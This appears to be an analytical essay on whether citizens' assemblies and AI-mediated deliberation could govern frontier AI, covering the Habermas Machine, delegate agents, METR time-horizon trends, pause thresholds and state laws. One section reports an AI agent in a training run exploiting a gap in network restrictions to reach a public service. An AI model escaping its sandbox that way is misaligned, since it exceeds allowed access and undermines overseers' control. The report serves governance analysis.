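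The European Union has more experience of deliberation across languages. Fortune (2023) recommended the EU's Conference on the Future of Europe as a precedent for AI, citing four panels of 200 randomly selected people, 5 million visitors to a multilingual website and 700,000 participants in events. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, an essay in favour of governing AI by lottery, counts ten European panels with about 2,000 members in all. These panels show that people can deliberate through interpreters, at least within a union that already shares institutions and rights. The website visits are much weaker evidence of deliberation, because people can visit a page without listening to anyone who disagrees.

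### How the Habermas Machine works

Human moderators and interpreters can serve only a limited number of groups. In AI-mediated deliberation, an AI system gathers, summarises or reconciles people's views, which could allow many more people to take part. The best-known system is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that people reasoning together under ideal conditions would reach agreement.

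Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it with 5,734 people in the UK. They usually worked in groups of five, on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16:

1. Each member privately writes a paragraph giving an opinion and the reasons for it.
2. A language model drafts many possible statements on behalf of the group.
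3. Another model uses each member's paragraph to predict how that person would rank the drafts.
4. The system counts these predicted rankings as if they were votes in an election. The method compares drafts in pairs, so two similar drafts don't split the vote.
5. The members rank the leading drafts themselves and write criticisms of the winner.
6. The system writes new drafts that take account of the criticisms. The members rank these too, and then choose between the original winner and the revised one.

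A round takes about 15 minutes, and the members never speak to one another. They preferred the revised statement about two-thirds of the time.

In 75 other groups, one member acted as mediator and wrote a statement to compete with the machine's. The other members preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. The mediators had some training and could earn a bonus, but they weren't professionals, so an experienced facilitator might well have done better.

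The machine also brought opinions closer together. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the gap between the two sides, so a group split 80% to 20% would score 60. The average score rose by about eight points, equivalent to one person in 25 moving to the larger side. In one set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 23% to 39%. Agreement didn't increase in groups whose members only read one another's opinions. It seemed to increase in rounds where the human mediator's statement won, so the mediation may matter more than the AI.

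Minorities averaged 29% of a group, and the first statements gave their views about that much weight. After the criticisms, that weight rose to 36%.

The researchers then held a "virtual citizens' assembly" with 200 people who matched the UK population on several traits. They discussed nine questions in three one-hour sessions. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, while opinions on Brexit didn't change. But the members heard no experts, so nobody can tell whether those who changed their minds about prison had learned anything about it. As the researchers acknowledge, ill-informed opinions can produce an ill-informed statement. Five people who know little about the risks of superintelligence could agree on something badly mistaken.

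Looking for common ground can also hide the decision people need to make. Almost everyone might endorse "AI development should continue only with strong safeguards", including some who think the present safeguards are strong enough and others who think no safeguards could be. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's related argument that a system designed to produce consensus may work against deliberation, and that Habermas himself did not want to steer discussion towards consensus. Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement can record a disagreement fairly. For a decision about superintelligence, the statement should record the disagreement, and members should then vote yes or no.

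### From five people to a thousand

In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) consider how to extend the method to 1,000 people. A modern language model could read all their opinions at once, but its summary might be bland, and nobody could easily check whether it had invented some of the views. They suggest dividing people into 100 online tables of ten. Each table would agree on a statement, each group of ten tables would reconcile its statements into one, and a last round would combine the ten results. Participants could inspect the text at every level. With groups of ten at each level, the world's six billion adults would need ten levels.

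Each level could lose some minority views. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 people share a worry, and a table mentions a worry only if at least three of its ten members raise it. With random seating, about seven of the 100 tables would mention it. If the later rounds followed the same rule, the final statement would almost certainly leave it out. The Habermas Machine's tendency to give minorities extra weight might help, but the layered version still needs testing with real groups.

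Weinberg thinks automated summaries can already obscure minority concerns. If 200 out of 10,000 comments on a transport plan concern its effect on one immigrant neighbourhood, a summary may group them under a vague heading such as "community impact". When people write in several languages, the summary often reflects the framing of the majority-language speakers. Weinberg wants participants to be able to see and correct how the system classifies their contributions. No international standard requires this, and few public bodies have the staff to inspect the tools they buy.

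AI can also support an ordinary assembly without replacing its discussions, so members keep the advantages of talking to one another. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Supercooperation* describes such an assembly in a district of Seoul, where 50 randomly chosen residents discussed climate policy and other citizens could send in opinions through an online platform.

### Agents that deliberate for people

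Even with an AI mediator, people have to read, write and come back for the next round. Some researchers have therefore built AI agents that take part on a person's behalf. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where an agent interviews its user and keeps notes on their views. The agent can then join discussions on its own, write an opinion and rank other agents' proposals. The user can correct it at any time, and a weekly email points out something the agent did that may need checking.

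At the time of the study, the site had 159 agents and 2,404 opinions. Agents that relied on their notes sounded more alike than agents that had interviewed their users about the topic, though this difference is uncertain because only 33 of the compared opinions came from such interviews. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase, "Technical safety governance is". Longer notes didn't make the opinions more distinctive. An agent with no information about its user's view may fill the gap with the language model's usual answer, which would likely explain the similarity. If so, a million such agents might add very little to what the model would produce without them.

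In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test in which 746 Americans divided budgets between AI safety priorities. Each person tried three methods. They rated their satisfaction at 7.6 out of 10 when they joined the discussion themselves, 6.9 when an agent spoke for them, and 6.1 when a single AI system interviewed them and wrote the policy. They found the first two methods about equally fair. However, everyone else in these discussions was an AI agent. When asked to compare using an agent with talking to other people, participants were evenly split.

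Agents can also give some people more influence than others. In almost 6,000 simulated discussions, an agent pulled the result further towards its user's preferences if the user had told it to write longer messages or be less cooperative. Influence also depended on the underlying model, with agents based on Anthropic's Claude having the most and those based on a Mistral model the least. If people learned to use these tactics, every discussion might fill up with long-winded, uncooperative agents. About 80% of the participants were at least moderately worried about manipulation.

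In an earlier trial, agents wrote general policies on AI instead of dividing a budget. They agreed at the first opportunity every time, so the researchers switched to budgets to create conflict. People are unlikely to agree so easily about superintelligence.

Participants also changed their minds slightly less when an agent spoke for them than when they took part themselves. Someone who sends an agent misses part of the purpose of deliberation, which is to hear arguments and perhaps be persuaded by them. That may be acceptable for a parking scheme, but not for an irreversible step in AI development, because an agent's prediction that its user would agree is only hypothetical consent.

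### Landemore's three tiers

In August 2026 Landemore proposed a way to consult the world quickly and improve the result later:

1. **Chatbot consultation.** AI companies ask their users what AI should do, what it should never do and who should govern it. Within months, AI models turn the answers into a draft constitution for AI, with regional differences shown separately.
2. **Live online deliberation.** People from different countries discuss and correct the draft together, with AI moderators.
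3. **Citizens' assemblies.** Countries hold their own assemblies, with referendums where possible. A concluding global assembly, which Landemore would like the UN to convene, then ratifies, amends or replaces the text.

If AI advances faster than expected, the world would at least have the draft. Landemore would prefer to start with in-person assemblies, but she doubts there is time. She turns to AI companies because ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta AI each reach roughly a billion people a month, which no government can match. Anthropic has tried something similar on a smaller scale, using an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries within a week.

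Those 81,000 people had all chosen to use Claude, and a survey of chatbot users would have the same bias. It would miss people who avoid AI on principle and the more than two billion people without internet access. OpenAI, Google and Meta don't offer their chatbots in China, so a consultation through those chatbots would also leave out most people in one of the two leading AI countries.

Landemore accepts that such a document would have limited legitimacy, but argues that men wrote most early democratic constitutions without women, and that later generations kept those constitutions and corrected the exclusion. This is a good defence of an interim text on how chatbots should behave, but it fails for an irreversible step because people left out of that decision could not correct it afterwards.

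She also cites an *Economist* investigation that found 25 leading AI models often expressed more extreme values than the average person in any of 88 countries. Some were more secular or individualist than any society on Earth. Using such models to summarise the world's opinions could skew the draft towards the values the models express.

### The companies as hosts

The most serious objection is that the companies would be running a consultation on their own future. A company could influence the result through the wording of the questions, the choice of users who see them, the model's replies and the final summary. If a user who isn't sure whether anyone should build superintelligence asks a chatbot about the risks, the answer would come from a company that may be trying to build it. Jurors in South Australia who suspected the government of bias could at least hold up its printed leaflets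 as evidence, but a billion private conversations would be much harder to inspect.

Many people would distrust the result even if the companies behaved perfectly. In the survey before the Swiss assembly, only 10% of respondents had high trust in technology companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 57% for universities. Half had little or no trust in the companies.

Landemore suggests that several companies' models could criticise one another's drafts, which would leave a record for outsiders to check. She concedes that a few companies would still control the models. Rival companies might expose one another's slant on some questions, but they share an interest in being allowed to continue developing AI. Landemore's *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (September 2026) calls for an assembly independent of both the companies and national governments, which would avoid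 this conflict of interest.

Even an independent organiser would choose from a small circle of specialists. Michiel Bakker, who first raised the idea of a global AI constitution, worked on both the Habermas Machine and HABERMOLT. Tino Cuéllar, a former judge who helped design Engaged California, is now Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, according to Gardels. These connections are natural in a new field and don't make anyone's work dishonest. But most of the evidence for AI-mediated deliberation comes from people who work with AI companies, so a world consultation should have some designers and auditors who don't.

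A better arrangement would use the companies for little more than their reach. A public body could write the questions with supporters and opponents of frontier AI, and include the option of not building it. Chatbots could pass on invitations to a random selection of users, who would answer on a website that the companies don't control. Local organisations could recruit people offline, as they did for the Global Assembly. Models from several countries could then independently summarise the same answers.

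The organisers should also put the question to a separate in-person assembly, with human moderators and members drawn from the whole population. If its answer differed from that of the online consultation, they would need to find out why before anyone claimed to know what the world's public wanted.

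## Whether deliberation can keep pace with AI

An in-person assembly takes months to organise, and a government may take years to act on its report. AI companies release several new models in that time. Public approval would mean little if a developer had already taken the step, so either the process has to become faster or developers have to wait for it.

### How long assemblies take

The meetings themselves are short. Involve, a British charity that organises assemblies, says in *What does the standard say?* that an assembly should last at least 30 hours, or four days, and preferably 45 hours. Česnulaitytė, in *Innovative Citizen Participation and New Democratic Institutions*, analysed 282 deliberative processes in OECD countries up to October 2019. The most common kind, the citizens' jury or panel, had 34 members on average and lasted four days. Only six were full citizens' assemblies,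 which by the OECD's figures met for about 19 days on average over 11 months.

Preparing an assembly and acting on its report take much longer:

| Process | From commissioning to report | From report to law or final decision |
|---|---|---|
| Ireland, abortion | 11 months | 18 months |
| France, climate | 14 months | 14 months |
| France, end of life | 7 months | 40 months |
| South Australia, nuclear waste | 6 months | 7 months, until the premier gave up the plan |
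| Ireland, gender equality | 23 months, with delays from the pandemic | 33 months, until voters rejected both amendments |

Members of Ireland's Citizens' Assembly spent about ten days on abortion, out of the 29 months between parliament's resolution and the new law. If they had finished in a single weekend, the law would have come at most five months sooner. Parliament and the voters used much of the remaining time to consider the question themselves, and they would need to do the same before an irreversible step in AI development.

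*Your one-stop shop to the world's best forms of citizen participation* describes a shorter format, the citizens' council, which usually has 15 members and lasts 1.7 days on average. These councils suit local problems, but 15 people are too few for a close decision. If 45% of the informed public would approve a proposal, a random group of 15 would still have a majority in favour about 35% of the time, compared with 13% for a group of 100.

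### How fast AI is improving

The best-known measure of AI's pace is the time horizon, which comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR first estimates how long a human expert needs for each of a set of tasks, mostly in software. It then has a model attempt the tasks and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the task's length. The model's time horizon is the task length at which this chance is 50%. A model with a two-hour horizon fails about half of the tasks that take an expert two hours.

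In November 2026 Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models had reached up to 27 hours. If the trend continues, horizons grow by a factor of 2^(*t*/3.6) in *t* months. METR (2026) had published slower estimates in January, which give a sense of how much depends on the doubling time:

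| Doubling time | Growth during a nine-month assembly | Growth over 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months (November estimate) | 5.7 times | 32 times |
| 4.3 months (January estimate, models since 2023) | 4.3 times | 18 times |
| 6.5 months (January estimate, models since 2019) | 2.6 times | 7 times |

The doubling time seems fairly reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The horizons were less certain, since a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

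A sixfold increase in a model's time horizon doesn't mean a sixfold increase in capability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. METR's main measure covers tasks with checkable answers, and models do worse where success depends on judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR's staff asked models to design new AI tests and judged none of the results useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, their test designs have improved from "clearly below the bar" a year ago to "borderline above the bar" for the newest models.

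Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes the sceptical case with data from inside AI companies. At an 80% success rate, extrapolations from METR's measure gave task lengths 33 times those in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times those in Google's. This gap is a good reason not to treat a 27-hour horizon as proof that AI can replace an engineer for three days. But OpenAI's figures also show fast improvement. In March 2026, its agents completed 23% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and in October they completed 46%. The rate doubled in seven months, which is less time than the Irish assembly took to report on abortion.

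Members of an assembly on AI would therefore have trouble knowing what they were discussing. In January 2026 the researcher Ajeya Cotra predicted a time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March METR had estimated 12 hours for a new model, up from five, and Cotra called her forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). Yet the November figure of 27 hours, measured on a new and harder set of tasks, was close to her original forecast. An assembly that met from January to November could have heard three different but honest accounts of the trend from the same expert community.

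Organisers also cannot assume that the pace of AI progress will stay the same. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, expects AI to automate AI research sooner than he had thought, which could speed up progress further, though he thinks a shortage of computing power for experiments might still slow it. Participants would do better to decide what level of risk is acceptable than to judge particular models, since that decision should last longer.

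### What developers do in the meantime

Whether AI development continues or stops while people deliberate can decide the matter before anyone votes, because every delay favours building if development continues and not building if it stops.

Suppose a company has a 5% chance each month of taking an irreversible step, and nothing prevents this until a law is in force. Over the 29 months of the Irish process, the chance that it would act before the public had decided is 1 − 0.95²⁹, or about 77%. If the process took only six months, the chance would still be 26%. If the company were required to wait and obeyed, the chance would be zero, however long the process took.

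Supporters of continued development can appeal to the legal principle that people may do what no law forbids. Governments worried about competition with China don't want to stop for an assembly that Chinese companies could ignore. A halt would also harm patients waiting for a cure, and an opponent of AI could use a consultation to prolong the halt indefinitely. Germany's search for a nuclear waste repository could take four decades longer than planned, although nobody set out to block it.

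Signatories of the Statement on Superintelligence want development to wait, because a mistaken halt can be reversed, unlike a mistaken step in development. Many rules already make developers wait for approval. A drug company can't sell a new medicine while the regulator considers whether it is safe, and Posiva couldn't start digging until Eurajoki's council and the national authorities had agreed. DemocracyNext suggests that deliberation about AI could be a way to "slow things down just enough" to reach legitimate decisions. But a meeting of randomly selected citizens doesn't slow development unless somebody tells developers to wait.

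Whether development continues or stops during deliberation also affects how people behave. If it continues, a company gains from prolonging deliberation by asking for more evidence, another panel of experts or a longer consultation. If it stops, the company has a strong reason to provide its test results quickly, but opponents gain from prolonging deliberation. AI companies hold most of the relevant information, so they are better placed than anyone else to speed up the process. This seems to favour making them wait before taking irreversible steps.

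The halt could be narrow and have a time limit. For example, a company might have to keep a model's weights secure but could still sell access to the model. The halt could lapse after a year unless voters extended it, not counting any time when a company withheld evidence. The time limit would protect people against an accidental permanent ban. A halt would work less well for handing AI research over to AI systems, because that happens gradually and a company could disagree with regulators about what it had to stop.

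### Permanent assemblies

A permanent assembly would save the months organisers spend recruiting members and setting rules. In Ireland and France, four or five months passed between the decision to hold an assembly and its first working session. At the current pace, AI's time horizon would more than double in those months.

The parliament of Belgium's German-speaking region, home to about 80,000 people, created a permanent citizens' council in 2019. Its 24 members serve for 18 months. They choose subjects and convene separate assemblies of randomly selected residents to study them. Parliament must discuss the recommendations with those residents and explain any that it rejects. The OECD guide *Eight ways to institutionalise deliberative democracy* lists this combination of a permanent body and temporary assemblies as one of its models. Paris has had a permanent assembly of 100 residents since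 2021, and in 2024 the city council adopted a bill on homelessness that came out of the assembly's work.

A permanent council on AI could follow new test results and call an assembly as soon as it saw a reason to. Members would also need less basic instruction. But lobbyists would have much longer to get to know them than they would with a four-day jury, and AI companies can afford many lobbyists. Fewer people can commit to 18 months than to a few weekends, so the volunteers would be less typical of the public. Short terms reduce both problems, though members then leave soon after they have learned the subject.

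Bodies meant to be permanent don't always last, either. Madrid set up a City Observatory of randomly selected residents in 2019, but a new city government replaced the residents with officials soon after taking power. A council that had just recommended stopping a profitable AI project would be an obvious target for similar treatment. Most of the delay occurs in parliament, and neither the Belgian council nor the Paris assembly has shown that it can make a parliament act within weeks.

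### Thresholds agreed in advance

People could also decide beforehand which developments should trigger a vote or a halt. Mongolia has a similar rule for its constitution. *What are the hard conversations happening around the world?* notes that Mongolia was the first country to require deliberative polling by law. Parliament must hold such a poll before it amends the constitution, and 669 citizens took part in the first one in 2017. However, a dangerous AI capability is much harder to recognise than a proposed amendment.

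If the threshold triggers only a vote, and development continues until the vote is over, it must be well below the dangerous level. With a doubling time of 3.6 months and a process lasting *t* months, the threshold should be no higher than the dangerous level divided by 2^(*t*/3.6). Suppose, purely for illustration, that AI becomes dangerous at a time horizon of 1,000 hours:

| Time needed for a decision | Highest safe threshold |
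|---|---|
| 3 months | 561 hours |
| 9 months | 177 hours |
| 18 months | 31 hours |

For an 18-month process, the threshold would be only slightly above the 27 hours that public models have already reached. A threshold that triggers an immediate halt doesn't need this margin, because the model stops improving while people decide.

Both kinds need a margin for measurement error. METR's estimate of 12 hours for the model that surprised Cotra had a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. If a law had required a halt at 24 hours, the model might have been far past the limit or, at the current pace, almost eight months short of it. METR has since added longer tasks, but Kinniment and colleagues still say capabilities are getting harder to measure. Lawmakers would have to specify whether to act on the best estimate or on the upper end of the range. Acting on the upper end would cause more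 false alarms. How many to accept is a value judgement that an assembly could make in advance.

Time horizon would also be a poor trigger for responding to some dangers. Whether a company may release a model's weights should depend more on whether the model could help an amateur make a biological weapon than on how well it writes software.

Companies control much of the evidence. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR access to internal data but redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. This concern is reasonable, since faster competitors could accelerate the race. But if a public threshold depended on similar evidence, voters would have to trust the testers about whether a model had crossed it.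 At least two independent teams should see the full evidence, and the company should have no say in choosing them.

OpenAI already uses a threshold of this kind for its own training. Fortune (2026) reports that automated monitors must alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. Staff must then pause the training run unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, so they don't need to prove the danger is real before stopping. A public threshold could work the same way, with a halt continuing until testers had resolved the doubt.

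### Four tasks for an assembly

Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, an essay on an online forum, divides the work of governing AI into four tasks:

- **Setting values.** An assembly decides what society wants from AI and how much risk it will bear.
- **Diagnosing incidents.** Specialists find out what went wrong, because this needs speed, technical knowledge and sometimes secrecy.
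- **Responding to emergencies.** Officials act quickly, within limits that an assembly has helped to set in advance.
- **Reviewing conduct.** An assembly later judges whether the institutions acted legitimately.

This division is sensible because it gives assemblies the work that can wait. The essay praises France's climate convention as an example of setting values, but the convention's members never decided how much climate risk to accept. The essay also gives no example of an assembly that has set limits on emergency action. Such limits could easily be too vague to restrain anyone, or too specific to cover an unforeseen accident.

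An incident at OpenAI suggests how the four tasks would work in practice. On 20 September 2026, an AI agent in a training run was supposed to search a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot service, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models and any use of them with tools. It said the pause would last until it had confirmed the gap was closed and tested the system further.

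An assembly could not have diagnosed a fault in network filtering in time to help, but months earlier it could have required the company to halt after any escape from a test environment, tell a regulator within a day, and get approval from someone outside the company before restarting. Instead, OpenAI set its own condition for resuming and judged when it had met it. Training resumed on 1 October, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, and Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported this on 24 October. An assembly reviewing the incident could ask why outsiders had no part in the decision and whether the tests justified resuming.

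### Whether a developer would stop for longer

The September pause is evidence that a leading developer can stop its most advanced work at short notice. OpenAI says it can now cut off a training job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The main obstacle to stopping is therefore not technical.

The pause lasted 11 days, however, and a nine-month assembly would need one about 25 times as long. OpenAI also had good reason to fix the specific fault it was working on, and it could expect to resume soon. If it waited for the public to decide whether to continue at all, the answer might be no, and meanwhile it would have to pay for idle computers while its rivals caught up.

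An earlier decision is closer to what an assembly would need. In August, OpenAI paused one kind of training, reinforcement learning, for two weeks on the models it was preparing to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* adds that its largest planned run remained on hold while it trained and tested smaller models. Holding back one large project while continuing other work disrupts a company much less than stopping everything, so a company might be able to do it for months. But OpenAI again chose the terms and could change them at any time.

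Days before the August announcement, OpenAI's rival Anthropic had argued that it didn't need to pause as long as its own safeguards held, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the company might coordinate a voluntary pause with other developers, though Siddiqui (2026) noted in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that agreement might be difficult. OpenAI has also promised to support international standards for "determining when and how development should slow or stop". A company that means this should be willing to say in advance how long it would wait for a public decision, and whether it would still wait if its competitors did not.

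## Whether a public decision could bind AI developers and states

A company that promises to wait for a public decision can change its mind. Other arrangements are harder to escape because somebody besides the company enforces them. They run from advice that anyone may ignore to a treaty between states:

| Form | Who could use it on frontier AI today | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Anyone who can pay for an assembly | Developers and governments can ignore it |
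| A promise to respond | Any AI company or government | Whoever made the promise can break it |
| A vote in a legislature | The US Congress, state legislatures, other parliaments | Lobbying, the president's veto and the limits of a country's reach |
| A referendum | Voters in about half of US states and in countries such as Switzerland | The US has no national referendum, and federal law can override state law |
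| A public veto in law | Nobody, until a legislature creates one | A later legislature can abolish or override it |
| A treaty | The US and China, with other countries | Neither trusts the other to comply |

### Input without control

The public has mostly given AI companies advice. *AGI and Democracy* (Lazar and Pascal, 2023) argues that giving input is different from holding control, because whoever asks for input decides which questions are open. Lazar, a philosopher, and Pascal, a former White House adviser, expect the public interest to clash with investors' interests at many points, such as the choice of training data. They expect investors to win when tens of billions of dollars have been invested.

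Lazar and Pascal want democracies to decide first whether to build artificial general intelligence. If democracies choose to build it, Lazar and Pascal think a strong public research programme should work alongside the companies. A government could stop its own programme by cutting the budget, which gives it more control than it has over a private company. But it would also have a project to defend, as South Australia's government did when it consulted people about nuclear waste. Lazar and Pascal also cite human cloning as a technology that societies chose to hold back. That choice was easier because few people wanted a cloned baby and no large industry depended on human cloning.

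In a forum post, the Odyssean Institute, which promotes its own method of deliberation, similarly complains that the teams in OpenAI's 2023 programme could only advise and that their work had no connection to the company's decisions about releasing models. The Institute compares the programme to market research. This is a little unfair, because one team asked who should make decisions about AI, though OpenAI had no obligation to act on the answer. The Institute also criticises Anthropic's public constitution, which influenced only part of one model's training. Participants contributed statements such as "AI should be more convenient", which suggests that nobody had told them enough about the task.

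### The companies' reply

AI companies can reasonably reply that if one of them let the public stop its work, less careful rivals would take the lead, so the rules have to cover the whole industry. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes that every leading company give independent evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and their governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to giving evaluators this access without waiting for other companies. Amodei adds that a slower pace would leave more time for public deliberation.

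*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlines a possible law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and slow frontier AI development more generally. Amodei still calls stopping or pausing development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because an authoritarian state might then build powerful AI first. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

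A company that asks to be bound by law is offering more than a consultation. But Amodei writes that society must have a say in how the technology is "used", which leaves out whether anyone should build it. Anthropic would also still decide for itself when to stop. Amodei cites bank supervisors as a precedent for the evaluators, but Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that these supervisors have influence only because the government can punish banks. Writing the evaluators into law would meet this objection if the law included penalties. Karpf also notes that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay Anthropic's sale of shares to the public.

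AI companies could make much firmer promises than they have so far. President Macron broke his promise to France's climate convention without penalty, but an AI company could sign a contract with a public body to pay several billion dollars if it took a specified step before the public had voted. Its investors would probably object, and the payment might not deter a company that expected superintelligence to earn it trillions.

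Landemore hopes for softer pressure. She compares her proposed global constitution for AI to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which governments and campaigners cite even though no court can enforce it. Countries that refused to take part might lose access to joint safety research or chips. Losing access to chips would put pressure on a country that imports them, but much less on the United States, whose companies design most of the best ones.

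### What the law requires now

On 29 September 2026, the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean AI in general. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the companies promised internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

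The accord creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*), but Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reports that Washington is considering giving it legal force. On 3 December the White House said the companies had agreed to form safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*).

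The accord might even make it harder for companies to honour a public decision to wait. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, recalls that Trump had threatened AI companies with criminal and regulatory action if they tried to slow development. Competition law can forbid rivals from agreeing to restrict output. The accord seems to allow the companies to meet and agree on safety standards, but Austin thinks the administration could still use competition law against a joint slowdown. A single company could wait for a vote without this risk, but its rivals could continue development in the meantime.

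OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are also setting up a body of their own, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, to coordinate safety tests and incident reports. They have modelled it on the organisation that polices American stockbrokers. Austin objects that nobody would supervise the new body, whereas a federal regulator supervises the stockbrokers' organisation.

Three American states have gone further than the federal government. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) compares their laws, and the law firm Morrison Foerster describes the Illinois audits in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Britain is seeking an international "Manchester Compact", which the prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced on 30 November in the statement *We need to draw a line in the sand*. He plans to pursue it during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027.

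| | Status | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Published safety frameworks, protection for whistleblowers, incident reports within 15 days |
| New York, RAISE Act | In force from 1 January 2027 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 72 hours, fines of up to $1 million for a first violation |
| Illinois, SB 315 | In force from the start of 2027 | Similar rules, with annual independent audits from 2028 |
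| White House accord | Voluntary | Internal controls, audits, oversight by boards |
| Manchester Compact | Proposed | Human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, beneficial use |

None of these makes development depend on public consent. A company could publish its safety framework, report every incident on time, pass its audits and still build superintelligence without asking anyone outside the company. The penalties are also small. New York's law applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so the largest fine for a first violation is less than 0.2% of a developer's annual revenue.

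The state laws would still help a public process, because assembly members need to know about incidents and audit results. A legislature could also build on these laws, for instance by requiring a company whose audit found a serious danger to wait for a public vote. The Manchester Compact has the advantage that the G20 includes both the United States and China, but a compact of principles would have no obvious penalty for breaches. Burnham has also indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

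### Legislatures, referendums and vetoes

Taiwan has already turned a mini-public's proposals on AI into binding law. In 2024, officials texted 200,000 randomly selected phone numbers to ask what should be done about scam advertisements made with AI. They then chose 447 volunteers by lottery to deliberate online in 44 groups. About 85% backed a set of measures that included making platforms liable for losses from fake advertisements. The resulting law passed with support from several parties.

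But hardly anyone defends fraud, so the politicians took little risk. The law also applied to platforms that wanted to keep their Taiwanese users. A Taiwanese ban on training superintelligence wouldn't apply to a company that trained it in California.

The US Congress could pass laws that bind most of the leading companies. In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, Leicht and Singer (2026) think Congress is unlikely to act in time. Trump could also veto a law he disliked, and overriding him would take two-thirds of both houses. Public opinion doesn't seem to be the main obstacle. Austin cites polls in which 57% of Americans wanted immediate federal regulation, and 86% would support independent safety standards even if these slowed development.

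Voters in some states could act without their legislators. California's citizens can put a law on the ballot by collecting signatures, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters there. Such a law could forbid training models above a certain size until a later vote approved it. The companies would fight it and can afford to. In 2020, Uber, Lyft and other app companies spent about $200 million on a California ballot measure that exempted them from treating their drivers as employees, and won with 59% of the vote. Even if the AI law passed, Congress could override it, or companies could move the training to Texas.

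A public veto in law would be stronger than a single vote, because developers would need permission each time they reached a listed step. *Dario Amodei Proposes Sweeping AI Policy Framework Across Five Fronts* (2026) describes Amodei's plan for compulsory outside testing of the largest models, with a government power to block unsafe releases. The plan resembles a public veto, but he models it on American aviation regulation, which checks whether an aircraft is safe and not whether the public wants it to fly. Blocking a release also comes too late for some dangers, since a company could already be using the model to design its successor.

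To add consent, a law could require two separate approvals, one from a safety regulator and one from voters. Finland's siting law works roughly this way. But a legislature that creates a veto can usually remove it. Congress overrode Nevada's veto, and even Sweden's government can override a municipality in some circumstances. A veto over superintelligence would therefore need constitutional protection, or at least a rule that only a large majority could set it aside. A company's allies in the legislature shouldn't be able to reverse the public's decision with a late addition to a budget bill.

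### The data-centre votes of November 2026

American voters have used something close to a local veto on AI data centres. On 3 November 2026 they voted on 41 measures to restrict data centres in ten states, by CNBC's count. They sided against the data centres in nearly every case, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*. Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers* reports that the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota.

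Opponents mostly complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution. A company that built its own power station and recycled its water might win the next vote without changing anything about its AI. The results are therefore good evidence that people will refuse a facility when they get the chance, but weak evidence about what they think of superintelligence.

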